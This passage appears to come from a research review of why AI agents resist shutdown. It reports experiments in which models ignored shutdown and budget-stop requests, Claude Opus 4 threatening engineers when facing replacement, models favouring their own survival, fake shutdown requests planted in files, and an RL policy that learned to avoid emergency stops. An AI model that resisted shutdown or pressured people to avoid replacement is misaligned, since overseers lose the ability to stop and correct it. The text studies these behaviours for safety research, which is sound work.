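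In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) moved the test into coding work. They inserted a shutdown request into recorded agent sessions and observed what the model did next. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for 63,000 tests. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

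Resistance was much rarer than in the math test. Models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Those rates depended on the signature check. In an earlier version without it, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%. An agent that can't verify a message telling it to stop may have good reason to ignore it. When the researchers planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. Training a model to distrust instructions hidden in its data could therefore make it look resistant to shutdown.

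In the version without signatures, the request models ignored most often was a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must stop. Models failed to comply with it 20.6% of the time on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.9% and 3.1% for an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer.

This result looks the most like an effect of budget limits in training. An agent that had lost reward by running out of tokens would learn to treat a low budget as a signal to finish quickly, as SWE-Master's agent learned to submit shortly before its turn limit. In response to one such request, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But a model can interpret the message as a deadline even if it never missed one in training. In the version with signatures, which had fewer failures to explain, a separate model sorted the stated reasons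 and put at most 4.2% of them in this category on any dataset.

Biyani and colleagues gave agents no chance to prevent a request from being sent, so their tests miss the kind of avoidance that would be the biggest worry about training on interruptions.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Each explanation for resistance makes a different prediction about when it should appear.

| Explanation | Does training need to contain interruptions? | When resistance should appear |
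|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing tasks despite obstacles | No | While a task is unfinished |
| Costly interruptions that the agent could avoid | Yes | More in models with more exposure, especially for stops like those in training |
| Text about machines that resist | No | Even without a task, and before reinforcement learning begins |
| Unclear instructions | No | While the model can't tell which instruction comes first |

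Agents trained to complete tasks often run into obstacles, such as failed commands or missing software, and earn the reward by working around them. A model trained this way might treat a shutdown notice as one more obstacle. The DeepMind result fits this explanation well, since compliance was complete once the task was done. Biyani and colleagues also found that in 12 to 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the dataset, the model said the task came first. They warn that stated reasons don't establish motives, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench included no reason.

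However, the exposure explanation predicts the same result in DeepMind's control, because an agent that has learned to protect its reward has nothing left to protect after it submits its answers. Only the exposure explanation predicts that models with more exposure to interruptions would behave differently from those with less, and developers haven't published the figures needed to check this.

A different kind of test supports the explanation based on text. In evaluations before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced (Euronews, 2026). Anthropic later attributed this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. It added that its post-training (everything after the initial training on text) "wasn't making it worse", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online,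 Anthropic says*. If that is right, interruptions during reinforcement learning didn't cause the threats. But this is the company's own account, and threatening an engineer is a different behavior from interfering with a shutdown mechanism.

Experiments confirm that text can have such an effect. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were trained on single replies treating the model's continued operation as worth preserving, then tested in 36 interactive scenarios. In one, a model acting as a university help desk kept recommending that it stay available through an account migration, although the user had repeatedly asked only for a short incident note. No rollout in that training could have been interrupted, because each example was a single reply. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, fictional stories about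 AIs behaving admirably improved its model's behavior in tests very unlike the stories.

Models can also favor their own survival when they have no task to finish. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) asked 23 models to decide on the same software upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. In most models, the assigned role overrode the merits of the upgrade more than 40% of the time. Unfinished work can't easily explain that, but the models might have been arguing for whichever side they were given.

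*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training typically scores single replies, so it had few opportunities to interrupt an agent during a task.

Unclear instructions account for much of the variation in the math test, but they can't be the whole explanation. In recorded developer conversations, 60.8% of the noncompliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Ambiguity also doesn't explain why a model resolves a conflict in favor of its task, so something in its training must have made finishing the task the stronger habit.

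### Inferring training from behavior

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's training contained many costly, avoidable interruptions, and then sees the model resist shutdown. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

$$P(E\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid E)\,P(E)}{P(R\mid E)\,P(E)+P(R\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E)}$$

where $E$ is exposure and $R$ is resistance. If exposed models resist 90% of the time and unexposed ones 80% of the time, the probability rises from 20% to only 22%. If unexposed models resist just 10% of the time, it rises to 69%. These are assumed numbers, but they show that the inference depends on how often a model resists without exposure, and nobody has measured that.

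Measuring the effect of training exposure would require training two copies of one model on the same tasks. One copy would lose reward to interruptions that it could avoid, and the other would be paused and resumed without losing any reward. No published study seems to have done this with a language model.

The nearest comparison is a simulated spacecraft landing task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026). The policy began with some skill at landing on a pad, and a supervisor triggered an emergency stop when the craft behaved badly. In one experiment, stops carried no penalty, so further training should have left the policy roughly as it was. But the algorithm treated each stop as termination, and the policy learned to avoid stops anyway. Its success at landing collapsed.

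The researchers fixed this by treating a stop as truncation, the correction described earlier for time limits, so the craft no longer lost its future reward when it was stopped. This supports the claim that losing future reward is enough to teach an agent to avoid stops, without explicit punishment. The craft could avoid stops only by flying differently, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would learn to disable the stop. Most language-model training also doesn't use the value estimates that caused the problem here.

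Researchers could use the ShutdownMod design to compare two language models, one trained with avoidable interruptions and one without. The design gives 3,000 responses per model on each dataset, but many come from the same task. The difference between the models would therefore have to be larger than the roughly one percentage point that 3,000 independent responses could detect near the 3.6% rate. The test would also need to let the agent influence whether a shutdown request arrives.

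Such a comparison could show what exposure can teach, but explaining a particular commercial model's behavior would still require knowing what its training environments contained. A model whose training rollouts were never interrupted could still interfere with a shutdown if it had learned to get past obstacles, read a story about a machine that refuses to be switched off, and received a prompt that doesn't say whether the task or the shutdown comes first. Interference in 97% of trials is therefore compatible with no exposure to interruptions.
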